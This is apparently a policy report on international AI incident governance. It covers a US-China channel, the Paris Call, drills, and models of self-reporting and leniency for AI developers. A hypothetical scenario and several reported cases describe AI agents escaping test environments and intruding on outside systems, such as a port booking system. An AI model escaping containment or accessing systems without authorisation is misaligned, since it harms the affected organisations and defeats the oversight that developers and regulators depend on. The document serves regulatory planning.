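| Paris Call, November | Serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible loss of control | None; signatories will study a mechanism | None | US, China, Google, Meta |
| International network of AI institutes | None | Staff who already work together | None | China |

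#### The US-China channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the channel in Washington in late September. The White House's one-sentence description, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to "SI incidents" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The description in *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, is also one sentence long.

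The main purpose of a channel like this is to keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, who asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how either government would convince the other that an agent's intrusion into sensitive infrastructure wasn't deliberate. A company can't give that assurance on a government's behalf.

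Experts interviewed by VOA, the American public broadcaster, differed on which incidents would trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have triggered an alert under Triolo's criterion but probably not under Chan's.

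Triolo added that each government would first need a rule requiring its companies to report incidents, and then technical staff to run the channel. The United States has no such federal rule, and California's excludes most breakouts that injure nobody, so American officials could have no reports to send to Beijing even with a working channel.

On 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for a direct channel for serious incidents but did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what either side should report or what should follow an alert.

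The talks in Shenzhen on 19 November produced no public announcement of any of these measures. Trump said that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what they are or when negotiations would begin. Bessent later said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement, which concerns weapons more than incident reports, is in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentioned coordination on AI safety and an action plan for the wider relationship, but Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* describes the plan's contents and timetable as unspecified.

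By 5 December neither government had said whether the channel was operating (Hà Nội Mới, *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*). That day the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China (Wickham, *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*). The two governments may have agreed on more in private, and a hotline between rivals can work without being public. But other countries' regulators can't plan around arrangements they haven't seen.

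#### The two declarations

The September call has wider support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore and Australia. The signatories want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. Australia's prime minister signed the call three days after his office learned of the Medicare breach and two days before he told the public.

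The Paris Call of 9 November is the only one of these arrangements that AI companies have signed. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the notification of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). Developers also promised to build in ways to interrupt their models, which a joint restriction would rely on. The French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026), and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

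The lack of a contact list matters more than the lack of sanctions. The earlier experiments suggest that promises without sanctions can work when regulators want the same thing, but only if each promise is specific enough for others to tell whether it has been kept. The Paris signatories could make their promises specific without a new summit by each publishing a telephone number and promising to pass on any report of an AI agent that enters a computer system in another signatory's country.

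#### The network of AI institutes

Governments founded the international network of institutes in 2024. Its members, which include Britain's and Japan's institutes, have already tested AI models together, including agents. The network's official task is measurement and evaluation, and it has no mandate to handle incidents.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, considers the network the best available host for cross-border teams of experts who could help in an AI crisis. It suggests starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. It also recommends drafting agreements before a crisis so that they are ready to activate. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had drafted a text years before other governments were ready to accept it.

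Experts from the network could help with classification and inspections, but regulators would still have to make the decisions because most of the institutes can't order a developer to do anything. The network's staff are mostly researchers who work office hours, so a duty rota would need new funding.

### What exercises can test

The simplest exercise is an unannounced telephone call to check that someone answers, which the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly makes to national contact points for nuclear accidents. The agency also runs larger drills, including full-scale ones every few years. In June 2025, more than 75 countries took part in a 36-hour exercise that simulated an accident at a Romanian nuclear power station. WHO's Western Pacific office holds a yearly exercise in which national focal points practise notifying an outbreak.

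These calls measure how often regulators miss notices, which the convention depends on. In the earlier example with five regulators, a joint restriction was not quite achievable when each had a 10% chance of missing the notice, but easily achievable when the chance was 5%. Monthly calls to each of the five offices would make 60 a year, with about 6 unanswered at the 10% rate and 3 at the 5% rate. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Weekly calls would make 260 a year, with about 26 or 13 unanswered, a difference that chance is unlikely to produce. The duty officer could make each week's five calls in half an hour.

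Larger exercises test whether officials know who decides. Britain's health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally when the WannaCry attack locked computers in hospitals across England in May 2017. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, later found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Some staff had to communicate by mobile phone and WhatsApp because they had lost their email.

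Exercises can also reveal problems that governments then fail to fix. In 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. By June 2020, with Covid-19 already widespread, they had fully dealt with 8 of the exercise's 22 lessons. A similar American exercise in 2019, Crimson Contagion, revealed confusion about which federal agency was in charge, and the same confusion recurred during the Covid-19 response the next spring.

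There is limited evidence that drills improve real responses. A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Skryabina and colleagues found that most studies relied on participants' own reports of their knowledge and confidence. Few compared how trained and untrained organisations performed in a real emergency. Such comparisons are difficult because emergencies are rare and well-prepared organisations differ in other ways too. Contact tests are justified even without such studies because they directly identify wrong telephone numbers.

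A useful yearly exercise for AI regulators would give them all the same case file and a time limit. Each would classify the incident alone, then vote, choose a response and draft its part of a statement, while developers' staff answered questions as they would in a real case. The organisers should include a fact that only one participant knows, because regulators will have to combine what they know in most real incidents.

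### A class 3 incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer in country A is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent escapes onto the internet and gets into the booking system of a container port in country B, where it changes 2,400 bookings. An earlier version of the agent is on sale in B and C, and thousands of companies in C use it. The developer is honest, and A, B and C have all adopted the response table. This month's duty officer is in C. Hour 0 is when the developer's monitoring raises an alarm.

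| Hour | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer stops the test and saves the logs | – |
| 1 | The developer phones the port, which disconnects its booking system | – |
| 3 | The developer reports to A's regulator | 24 |
| 5 | After a call from A, the duty officer sends one notice naming all the recipients | 9 |
| 7 | B's contact, whom the duty officer has woken by phone, acknowledges it | – |
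| 12 | A and C choose class 2, and B chooses class 3 | 29 |
| 14 | C changes its vote, so the incident is in class 3 | 29 |
| 30 | C announces that it can't legally impose a restriction in time | 39 |
| 48 | The restrictions begin, and the regulators publish a joint statement | 75 |
| 144 | Inspectors from A and B arrive at the developer's offices | 171 |

The regulators disagreed in good faith at hour 12, because the developer had written "unknown" for the time of the break-in. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was about $3 million and confined to one country, so class 2 looked right. But the port's records showed that the agent had first logged in 31 hours before the alarm, which made the incident class 3 under the 24-hour rule for unnoticed activity. B's regulator shared the login record, C's changed its vote, and A's agreed soon afterwards.

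Because the cause was still unknown, the regulators had to impose some restriction by hour 75, 72 hours after the report. A ordered the developer to stop tests that could reach the internet. B ordered it to switch off the function that lets the released agent log in to other companies' systems. C's law requires a hearing first, which takes ten days, so its regulator gave notice at hour 30 and asked the developer to switch the function off voluntarily, which it agreed to do. The agent's other functions stayed available, and most companies in C noticed little change.

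The statement at hour 48 described the intrusion, the class and the restrictions, and promised an update within a week. It did not explain how the agent had entered the port's system, because the port was still repairing the weakness.

A's regulator led the inspection, and B's brought the port's logs. On day 9 they found the cause, a server in the test environment that was supposed to deliver software updates but also passed on other traffic. The developer replaced it, and an outside laboratory tried for three days to get an agent out by the same route and failed. All three countries lifted their measures on day 13, three days before they were due to expire.

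Parts of the schedule have little slack. If B's contact point had been an inbox that staff read once a day, B might have voted a day late, after A and C had already settled on class 2. The regulators would then have sent formal questions instead of imposing a restriction. If A's law had prohibited its regulator from informing foreign ones, as California's appears to, the notice would have depended on the developer's consent or on a direct report to B and C.

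The developer also reported much faster than most current rules require. Under the five-day limit in the EU's Code of Practice, its report could have arrived as late as hour 120. The regulators would then have imposed their restrictions around day 7, while the same untested server was still connected and the port's staff still didn't know who had changed their bookings.

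## Make truthful reporting the developer's better choice

The developer in the port example told a regulator within three hours and withheld nothing, but another developer might have waited. A developer usually learns of an incident before any regulator does, and it can see from the published response table that class 2 would bring formal questions, while class 3 would bring an inspection and probably a restriction. A predictable response helps regulators rely on each other, but it also shows a developer what it could avoid by understating the incident. Regulators can offset this by ensuring that a developer fares better if it reports truthfully than if it understates.

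### When a firm gains by reporting itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard model. A regulator detects a hidden violation with probability p and imposes a fine s. A firm that reports the violation itself pays a smaller fine r with certainty. If the firm cares only about money, it reports when r ≤ ps, meaning the reduced fine is no larger than the average cost of hiding. With a 20% chance of detection and a fine of 100, hiding costs 20 on average, so the firm reports if the reduced fine is 20 or less.

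If the regulator sets the reduced fine at exactly 20, a violation costs the firm as much on average as before, so the discount doesn't encourage more violations. But the regulator no longer has to investigate firms that come forward. Arun Malik, an economist working separately on pollution, also showed in 1993 that self-reporting can achieve the same compliance for less money.

*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) adds that self-reporting leads to better cleanup, because a firm that reports a violation can start cleaning up at once, while a firm that hides one cleans up only if it is caught. For AI incidents, this benefit may matter more than the savings on investigations. The port disconnected its booking system within an hour because the developer phoned, which a developer trying to keep the intrusion secret could not have done.

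Firms that hide violations also spend money on avoiding detection, and self-reporting reduces this spending, according to *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021), which summarizes Innes's later work. An AI developer might avoid detection by keeping fewer logs, which would also make it harder for its own engineers to find out what went wrong.

A regulator that already has evidence can offer a smaller discount for reporting. The smallest discount that makes reporting the developer's better choice is s(1 − p), which is 80 when the chance of detection is 20% but only 10 when it reaches 90%. Kaplow and Shavell therefore favour a large reduction for an early confession and a small one for a confession made after investigators have built most of their case. A developer would get the full discount for reporting before any victim or researcher had noticed the incident, and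 very little for reporting after a journalist had asked about it.

### Three regulators and one hidden incident

Now suppose three regulators can each fine a developer 100 for a hidden incident, or 30 for one it reported. Each has a 20% chance of detecting a hidden incident, independently of the others. Reporting to all three costs the developer 3 × 30, or 90. If each regulator acts only on its own evidence, hiding costs an expected 3 × 0.2 × 100, or 60. The developer therefore hides the incident, even though each regulator would cut its fine by 70% for reporting.

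If the regulators pool their evidence, any one of them can alert the other two. The chance that all three miss the incident is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so the chance that at least one detects it is 48.8%. If one does, all three fine the developer. The expected cost of hiding the incident is therefore 0.488 × 300, or about 146, so the developer now reports it.

| | Each acts on its own evidence | All three pool their evidence |
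|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given regulator can act on a hidden incident | 20% | 48.8% |
| Average cost of hiding | 60 | 146 |
| Cost of reporting | 90 | 90 |
| Cheaper choice | Hide | Report |
| Highest reduced fine per regulator that still makes reporting worthwhile | 20 | 48.8 |

In this example, the regulators agreed to share their findings with each other, which more than doubled the reduced fine they could charge without leading the developer to hide the incident. They did not hire more inspectors or raise a fine.

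Two regulators can achieve much of this without the third. If two pool their evidence and the third acts alone, hiding an incident costs the developer 72 + 20, or 92, slightly more than the 90 for reporting it to all three. Regulators with similar confidentiality laws could therefore start before the others are ready, although a small error in the estimates could reverse a result this close.

The developer must also believe the detection rate. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) simulates AI companies that see how much a regulator invests in detection before choosing whether to develop safely. Good regulators changed the companies' behaviour only if their detection rate was high enough. Paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies worked badly, because the companies adapted to the regulators' effort, which left regulators little reason to keep improving their methods.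 Ministers could make the same mistake by judging an office on how many concealed incidents it uncovers, since a working reporting scheme would leave it few to find.

### Reporting a lower class than the truth

A developer that can't hide an incident may still understate its severity. Suppose the developer loses 100 from the regulators' whole response to a class 3 incident, including the restriction, and 10 from their response to a class 2 incident. Reporting a class 3 incident as class 2 then reduces its loss by 90 if the regulators believe the report.

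Let p be the chance that they discover the truth. They then impose the class 3 response and an extra penalty M for the false report. Understating costs 10(1 − p) + p(100 + M) on average, and telling the truth costs 100. The developer therefore has no reason to understate if

M ≥ 90(1 − p)/p.

This is a special case of the condition that Kaplow and Shavell derive for firms choosing which of several violations to admit.

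| Who checks the report | Chance of discovering the truth | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator alone | 20% | 360 |
| Two with pooled evidence | 36% | 160 |
| Three with pooled evidence | 48.8% | 94 |

The extra penalty must be large because most lies succeed. A regulator acting alone would have to punish the lie with a penalty more than three times as heavy as the class 3 response itself. American pollution law already punishes failure to report as a separate offence. Kaplow and Shavell note that a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances may face fines or imprisonment, in addition to any penalty for the release. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) had earlier drawn on American law to model a firm that faces both a pollution standard and a duty to report, neither of which regulators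 can enforce perfectly.

Most AI laws can't punish a false report heavily enough to deter it under the model. Suppose each unit in the example is worth $100,000, so that a class 3 response costs the developer $10 million. The extra penalty would have to be $36 million with one regulator and about $9.4 million with pooled evidence. California's limit of $1 million per violation is far below both, unless a court counts one false report as many violations. With a $1 million penalty and a 20% chance of discovery, a developer gains by understating an incident whenever doing so saves more than $250,000. Pooling evidence raises that threshold to only about $950,000, and a restriction on a popular function could easily cost the developer more.

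The European limit on fines, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, is enough to deter understatement in the pooled case. For one regulator acting alone, it is enough only if the developer's turnover is above roughly €1.2 billion. If its law allowed it to share evidence, California could therefore deter understatement better by passing its evidence to Brussels than by fining the developer itself.

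Regulators may be more likely to catch an understated incident than a hidden one, because they have a report to start from. They should concentrate their checks on reports in the low severity classes, since developers gain nothing by exaggerating an incident.

### What the model leaves out

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes that a firm knows exactly what it did, knows its chance of detection, and cares only about fines, not its reputation. My three-regulator version also assumes that regulators detect incidents independently, and each of these assumptions can fail.

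#### Regulators may all depend on one source

If three regulators all learn about incidents from the same journalist, either all of them find out or none do. Pooling then leaves the detection rate at 20%, and the expected cost of hiding is 60 again. In practice, their sources will overlap in only some cases. With the figures above, the developer goes back to hiding once the sources overlap completely in more than about 65% of cases.

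The overlap could have been that high in 2026, when most governments learned of the intrusions from company announcements and the press. Regulators gain most from pooling information when their sources differ. A data protection authority hears from people whose records have leaked, a cyber agency sees suspicious traffic, and an AI regulator may receive tips from a developer's staff.

Regulators may also detect an incident but be unable to prove it. If two in five of the pooled cases failed for lack of evidence, the average cost of hiding an incident would drop from 146 to 88, just under the cost of reporting it.

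#### Publicity can cost more than the fine

A developer may fear headlines and lost customers more than regulators. Suppose publicity about the incident costs it R. Reporting costs 90 + R if the regulators publish the report. Hiding costs 146 + 0.488R, because the incident becomes public only if somebody discovers it. Reporting is cheaper only if R is below about 110, so a developer with a valuable reputation may hide the incident even when regulators pool their evidence.

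The result changes if customers punish a cover-up more than an incident. If a developer that hides an incident loses 2R when exposed, reporting costs it less for any R up to about 2,350. Regulators can encourage customers to make this distinction by stating publicly whether a developer came forward on its own. They can also reduce R for minor incidents by publishing totals without company names, although victims would still need to know whose system had harmed them.

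#### The developer may not know

No discount can persuade a developer to report something it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach for weeks. Kaplow and Shavell list ignorance among the reasons some firms don't report, along with discounts that are too small and underestimating the risk of detection.

Excusing ignorance would make this worse. Suppose each regulator charged the reduced fine of 30 whenever a developer truthfully said that it hadn't noticed an incident. A developer with poor monitoring would pay 90 in 48.8% of cases, or 44 on average. A developer with good monitoring would find and report every incident and pay 90 each time, about twice as much.

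If unnoticed incidents bring the full fine instead, the careless developer pays 146 on average, and monitoring is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 56 per incident. Regulators could make an exception for a developer whose monitoring met an agreed standard. The extra penalty M should apply only to developers that knew the truth. Otherwise, an engineer's honest mistake in a first estimate could cost the company millions, and the company would delay its report until it was certain of every detail.

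#### A small industry may behave differently

Most of the theory assumes many competing firms, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Rablen and Samuel modelled industries with few firms and found that self-reporting always makes society better off but can lower compliance, because the regulator's best policy may be to audit less when firms report themselves. If auditing a small firm costs as much as auditing a large one, compliance falls in concentrated industries and rises in competitive ones. The result reverses if audit costs grow with firm size.

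AI regulators can't be sure which case applies to them, though auditing a company that runs billions of tests presumably costs more than auditing a start-up. They could avoid the problem by using the money they save on reported incidents to look for hidden ones.

### Does leniency work in practice?

The longest experience with rewarding self-reporting comes from competition law. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has automatically granted immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, if no investigation has begun. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tested the policy's effect using all US cartel indictments and similar filings over 20 years. Undetected cartels can't be counted, so Miller inferred them from a model of how cartels form and collapse. Discoveries rose after the reform and then fell below their earlier level, which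 is the pattern to expect if leniency first exposes existing cartels and then deters new ones.

Other findings are less favourable. Steffen Brenner studied European cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the EU's first leniency programme made collusion harder. Zhou and Gartner report in *Delays in Leniency Application* that, in 16 years of European Commission decisions, firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80–90% of American applications arrived after the Department of Justice had opened an investigation. Many firms seem to confess because they expect investigators to catch them anyway. In *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes*, a 2023 background note for the OECD, Lapenta concludes that authorities need severe sanctions and their own means of detection, and shouldn't rely too heavily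 on leniency.

Evidence from cartels probably overstates what leniency alone would achieve with AI developers, because a developer that hides an incident has no fellow conspirator. Each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first, and laboratory experiments suggest that this distrust deters cartels even when the authority has no chance of detecting them itself. A developer's nearest equivalents to fellow conspirators are its employees, outside testing firms and the victims, none of whom has much to gain from a race to confess.

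Environmental law is a closer comparison because a firm that breaks the law usually acts alone. Under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it. The company must still give up any money it made from the violation.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Those that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but the study found no evidence of either among facilities with poor records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) judged that the companies had earned the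 lighter treatment because their compliance improved. However, the companies chose to disclose, and some may have been planning to improve anyway.

Companies tend to disclose lesser violations under the policy. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that disclosed violations were more often paperwork failures, and less often emissions violations, than those the EPA found by its usual methods. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had broken environmental law without using the policy. It also found that companies used the policy for lesser violations, and that large companies used it more than small ones.

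That study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose, which contradicts the self-reporting model. Short and Toffel support the model, concluding that regulators have to spend heavily on enforcement before companies will report themselves. The disagreement matters for AI because pooled evidence works only by making developers fear detection.

AI regulators should expect the same bias towards small matters. A developer could send them dozens of class 1 reports, earn a reputation for openness and still conceal a class 3 incident, so the number of reports is a poor measure of honesty. The EPA's inspector general also found in 2022 that the agency lacked adequate controls for checking whether disclosures qualify for the discount, according to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*.

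### Leniency from several authorities at once

A developer that reports an incident to one regulator may be giving evidence to all the others. Suppose the three regulators pool their evidence, but only two offer the reduced fine. Reporting now costs 30 + 30 + 100, or 160, while hiding still costs 146. The developer hides the incident, and the two lenient regulators lose a report because the third doesn't reduce its fine. The third would have to cut its fine for reported incidents to 86 or less to change the result.

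Sharing evidence without sharing leniency can therefore be worse than sharing neither. Regulators who agree to pool evidence should agree at the same time to honour each other's discounts on fines, or at least not to use a developer's own report as the sole ground for a full fine.

Competition authorities face this problem with international cartels. In the EU, a company that applies to the Commission for leniency can keep its place in the queue at national authorities by sending them short summary applications while the Commission decides who will take the case. Companies also often sign waivers that let authorities in different countries discuss their confessions.

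Coordinated leniency can be worth a lot to a company that reports wrongdoing. Lufthansa reported a price-fixing cartel among air cargo carriers and received immunity in both the United States and the EU. The European Commission fined eleven other airlines a total of about €799 million in 2010. A court annulled that decision on procedural grounds, but the Commission imposed nearly the same fines again in 2017.

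AI regulators could copy the summary application. The single incident form could include a box in which the developer asks all the recipients for leniency, and each recipient would treat the time on the form as the time of the request. A regulator that can't promise leniency under its own law should say so on the form, so that the developer knows before filing.

### Confidential reports in aviation

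Fines matter less for near misses, which often break no rule. But people who could describe a near miss may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs or reputations.

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood a landing clearance and crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

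The FAA started a reporting programme the next year. It soon concluded that people would speak more freely to an organisation that couldn't punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics write to NASA, whose staff remove their names before sharing what they have learned. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the penalty for anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or people who have broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

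Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Its air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase must mostly reflect incidents that controllers had previously left unreported. It shows how little the authorities had known about such incidents, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

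An AI safety institute could receive incident reports, as NASA does in aviation. Britain's AI Security Institute can't order a developer to do anything. That is a weakness when a developer needs to be restricted, but it helps here because an engineer who describes a failed safeguard to the Institute isn't speaking to a prosecutor. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would have suited this kind of reporting, because nobody outside the company was yet known to have been harmed and another developer might have recognised the pattern.

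Keeping reports confidential conflicts with pooling evidence, because engineers would stop reporting if their reports reached the regulators who fine their employer. Aviation handles this by excluding accidents and crimes from protection. AI regulators could accept reports of class 1 events through the confidential channel and pool all evidence about classes 2 to 4. The institute would need to tell engineers beforehand that it will pass on any report of immediate danger to people.

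### What AI developers say they report

Before 2026, developers had published little about how they would report their own incidents. The Future of Life Institute reviewed their public commitments in late 2025 and found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some had made narrower promises, which covered what a model could do but not what one had already done. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability that posed an unmitigated risk to public safety.

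The companies were more open about other people's wrongdoing. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly published reports on hackers, propagandists and criminals who had misused their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though it is unclear exactly how they use the agreement. This difference in openness fits the model's prediction about reputation, because a company looks vigilant when it exposes a hacker but careless when it admits that its own agent hacked somebody.

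The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the most specific answer about emergencies. It told the Institute that it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours about certain kinds of risk. OpenAI said that it had on-call staff and could quickly withdraw a model worldwide. Neither answer commits the company to telling regulators in other countries.

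OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed a legal duty to report incidents when they spoke to Australia's parliament, and they may have had a commercial reason. Under a voluntary system, a developer that reports suffers bad publicity while a silent competitor doesn't. A duty that binds every developer reduces that disadvantage.

### Employees, customers and victims

Employees can raise the detection rate more cheaply than inspectors can. Suppose 50 people at a developer know about a hidden incident, and each has a 1% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does is 39.5%. If three regulators already pool their evidence, this raises the detection rate from 48.8% to 69% and reduces the extra penalty needed to deter understatement from 94 to about 40.

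Angelucci and Han studied companies whose employees may break the law on the job. They found that reducing sanctions for employees who come forward deters violations without more audits, and that the best scheme combines reports from employees and companies. Such a scheme might protect an engineer who wrongly switched off a safeguard and then told the regulator, even if the company said nothing.

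Some authorities pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to reward the first manager or company to bring hard evidence of an undetected cartel. For AI incidents, rewards could tempt staff to go to a regulator before telling colleagues who could stop the system. Paying only people who have also raised the alarm internally, unless doing so would endanger them, would reduce that risk.

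*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. California's SB 53 followed the first recommendation in part. It forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered that an agent had read files at a foreign company would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

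The EU's AI Office has three channels, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes.

| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider that the Office supervises | Yes, with a secure inbox for follow-up questions |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on another company's general-purpose model | No |
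| General complaints | Any person or organisation, but not about the duties of general-purpose model providers | No |

The secure inbox is particularly useful because officials can ask an anonymous engineer which logs to request. But the three channels leave out some victims. The payroll firm in Dublin would know that an agent had copied its records and might suspect that the developer had not reported it. Unless the firm also built products on the developer's model, none of the three channels would be meant for its complaint. It could still write to the AI Office or the Irish authorities, as Services Australia's correspondents do, and hope that the message reached the right person. A fourth form for victims, with submissions copied to every regulator that follows the response table, would collect the evidence that developers can control least.

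### Does leniency excuse harm?

A reduced fine can look like a reward for causing an incident. If two developers do the same damage, the one that confesses pays 90 and the one that regulators catch pays 300. Victims may feel that the confession and the discount have nothing to do with what happened to them.

The example answers part of the objection. When the three regulators act separately, the developer hides the incident and pays 60 on average. With pooled evidence and the discount, it reports the incident and pays 90. An incident then costs the developer 50% more, even though the fine for each reported case is lower, because the developer pays every time.

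But pooling without any discount would cost the developer 146, so the regulators have given up some deterrence in return for the report. They could recover most of it by raising the reduced fine from 30 to 45. Reporting would then cost 135, still less than hiding. However, the higher fine works only if the real detection rate is at least 45%, while a fine of 30 works from 30% upwards. Regulators with little experience of detecting AI incidents should probably start with the lower fine and raise it as they learn how many incidents they miss.

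Leniency should apply only to fines. A developer that reports should still compensate its victims and repair the fault, and regulators should still restrict a dangerous model, however honest its developer has been. Leniency therefore won't persuade a developer to report a class 3 incident if a restriction would cost it far more than any fine. In those cases, regulators must rely on detection and on the extra penalty for lying.

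Some developers will deserve no discount. The EPA doesn't normally extend its policy to a company that repeats a violation at the same facility within three years, and Toffel and Short's findings on facilities with poor records suggest such limits are sensible. AI regulators could apply the same rule to incidents with the same root cause. A developer whose agent escapes a second time through a server it had promised to replace would then pay the full fine, even if it reported the escape within the hour.

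## Protect the agreement from developers who exploit its rules

A developer can report truthfully and still avoid the regulators' response, so penalties for false reports don't stop it. Because the rules are public, it can arrange its reports, offices and lawsuits around them. Most of the tactics below weaken the response to one incident or in one country. Telling regulators different things does more damage, because the convention depends on regulators sharing the same signal.

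### Splitting one incident into several

Suppose an agent breaks into eight companies in one country and does $3 million of damage to each. The total of $24 million is well above the $10 million threshold for class 3, but the developer could accurately report eight separate class 2 incidents. Regulators would then see a series of reports about the same model, each with damage below that threshold.

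Grouping incidents by root cause works only if regulators can find the cause, and the developer knows the most about it. Regulators could count all incidents involving the same model version as one until the developer shows that the causes differ. This would group some unrelated incidents when a model is popular, so the developer needs a quick way to separate them, such as giving inspectors the logs. Developers should also have to list on the reporting form any other reports they have filed, in any country, in the past six months.

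In an experiment in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a regulator refused a licence to any provider whose evidence matched one of several prohibited patterns. A provider that mixed the patterns got a licence, because the mixture differed from each one. When the regulator prohibited all the mixtures too, the provider stopped applying. The four-class scheme has the same gap, since an incident that falls just short of several conditions meets none of them. Regulators could raise the class by one when an incident comes close to two limits.

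### Calling a deployment a test

A developer might let 200 companies use an unreleased model as a "research preview", or use it to run its own business. Mehta notes that developers often use their most capable versions internally before release, when few rules apply. A supposed test looks more like a deployment if outsiders pay for it, it handles real customers' data, or it has no end date.

The incident classes already apply whether or not a developer sells the system, so an agent that changes a port's bookings belongs to the same class either way. The difficulty is that some regulators have legal powers only over products on the market.

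California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) avoided this problem with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, because it issued permits for both testing and deployment. It suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits together (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), so the company couldn't keep its empty cars on the road by calling the trips tests. Most AI regulators don't issue permits for testing or deployment.

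### Choosing the most lenient home

If a developer's home regulator leads the investigation, the developer can influence who investigates it by moving its headquarters or transferring a model to a subsidiary. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes shifting functions across organisational or national borders as a rational response to rules that get stricter as risk rises. Likely signs of this are a head office with few engineers or a move shortly before a risky release.

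Regulators could fix a developer's home as the place where the people who could order a model's shutdown worked when its training began. A friendly regulator also helps a developer less because the lead passes to another regulator halfway through the time limit. Restrictions have a 72-hour limit, so the developer gains at most 36 hours.

Mehta considers universal agreement unrealistic but thinks that common baseline standards in the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter this kind of move.

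### Threatening to leave a market

In the restriction game, a regulator that joins its counterpart's restriction gains only 1 point over waiting. If a developer threatens to leave the country in response, and its departure would do more than 1 point of harm, the regulator does better to wait, even if it is certain that its counterpart will restrict. The developer will probably make the threat in private, to a regulator with a small market. It can bear to leave a country that brings in 3% of its revenue, but not five countries that together bring in 60%.

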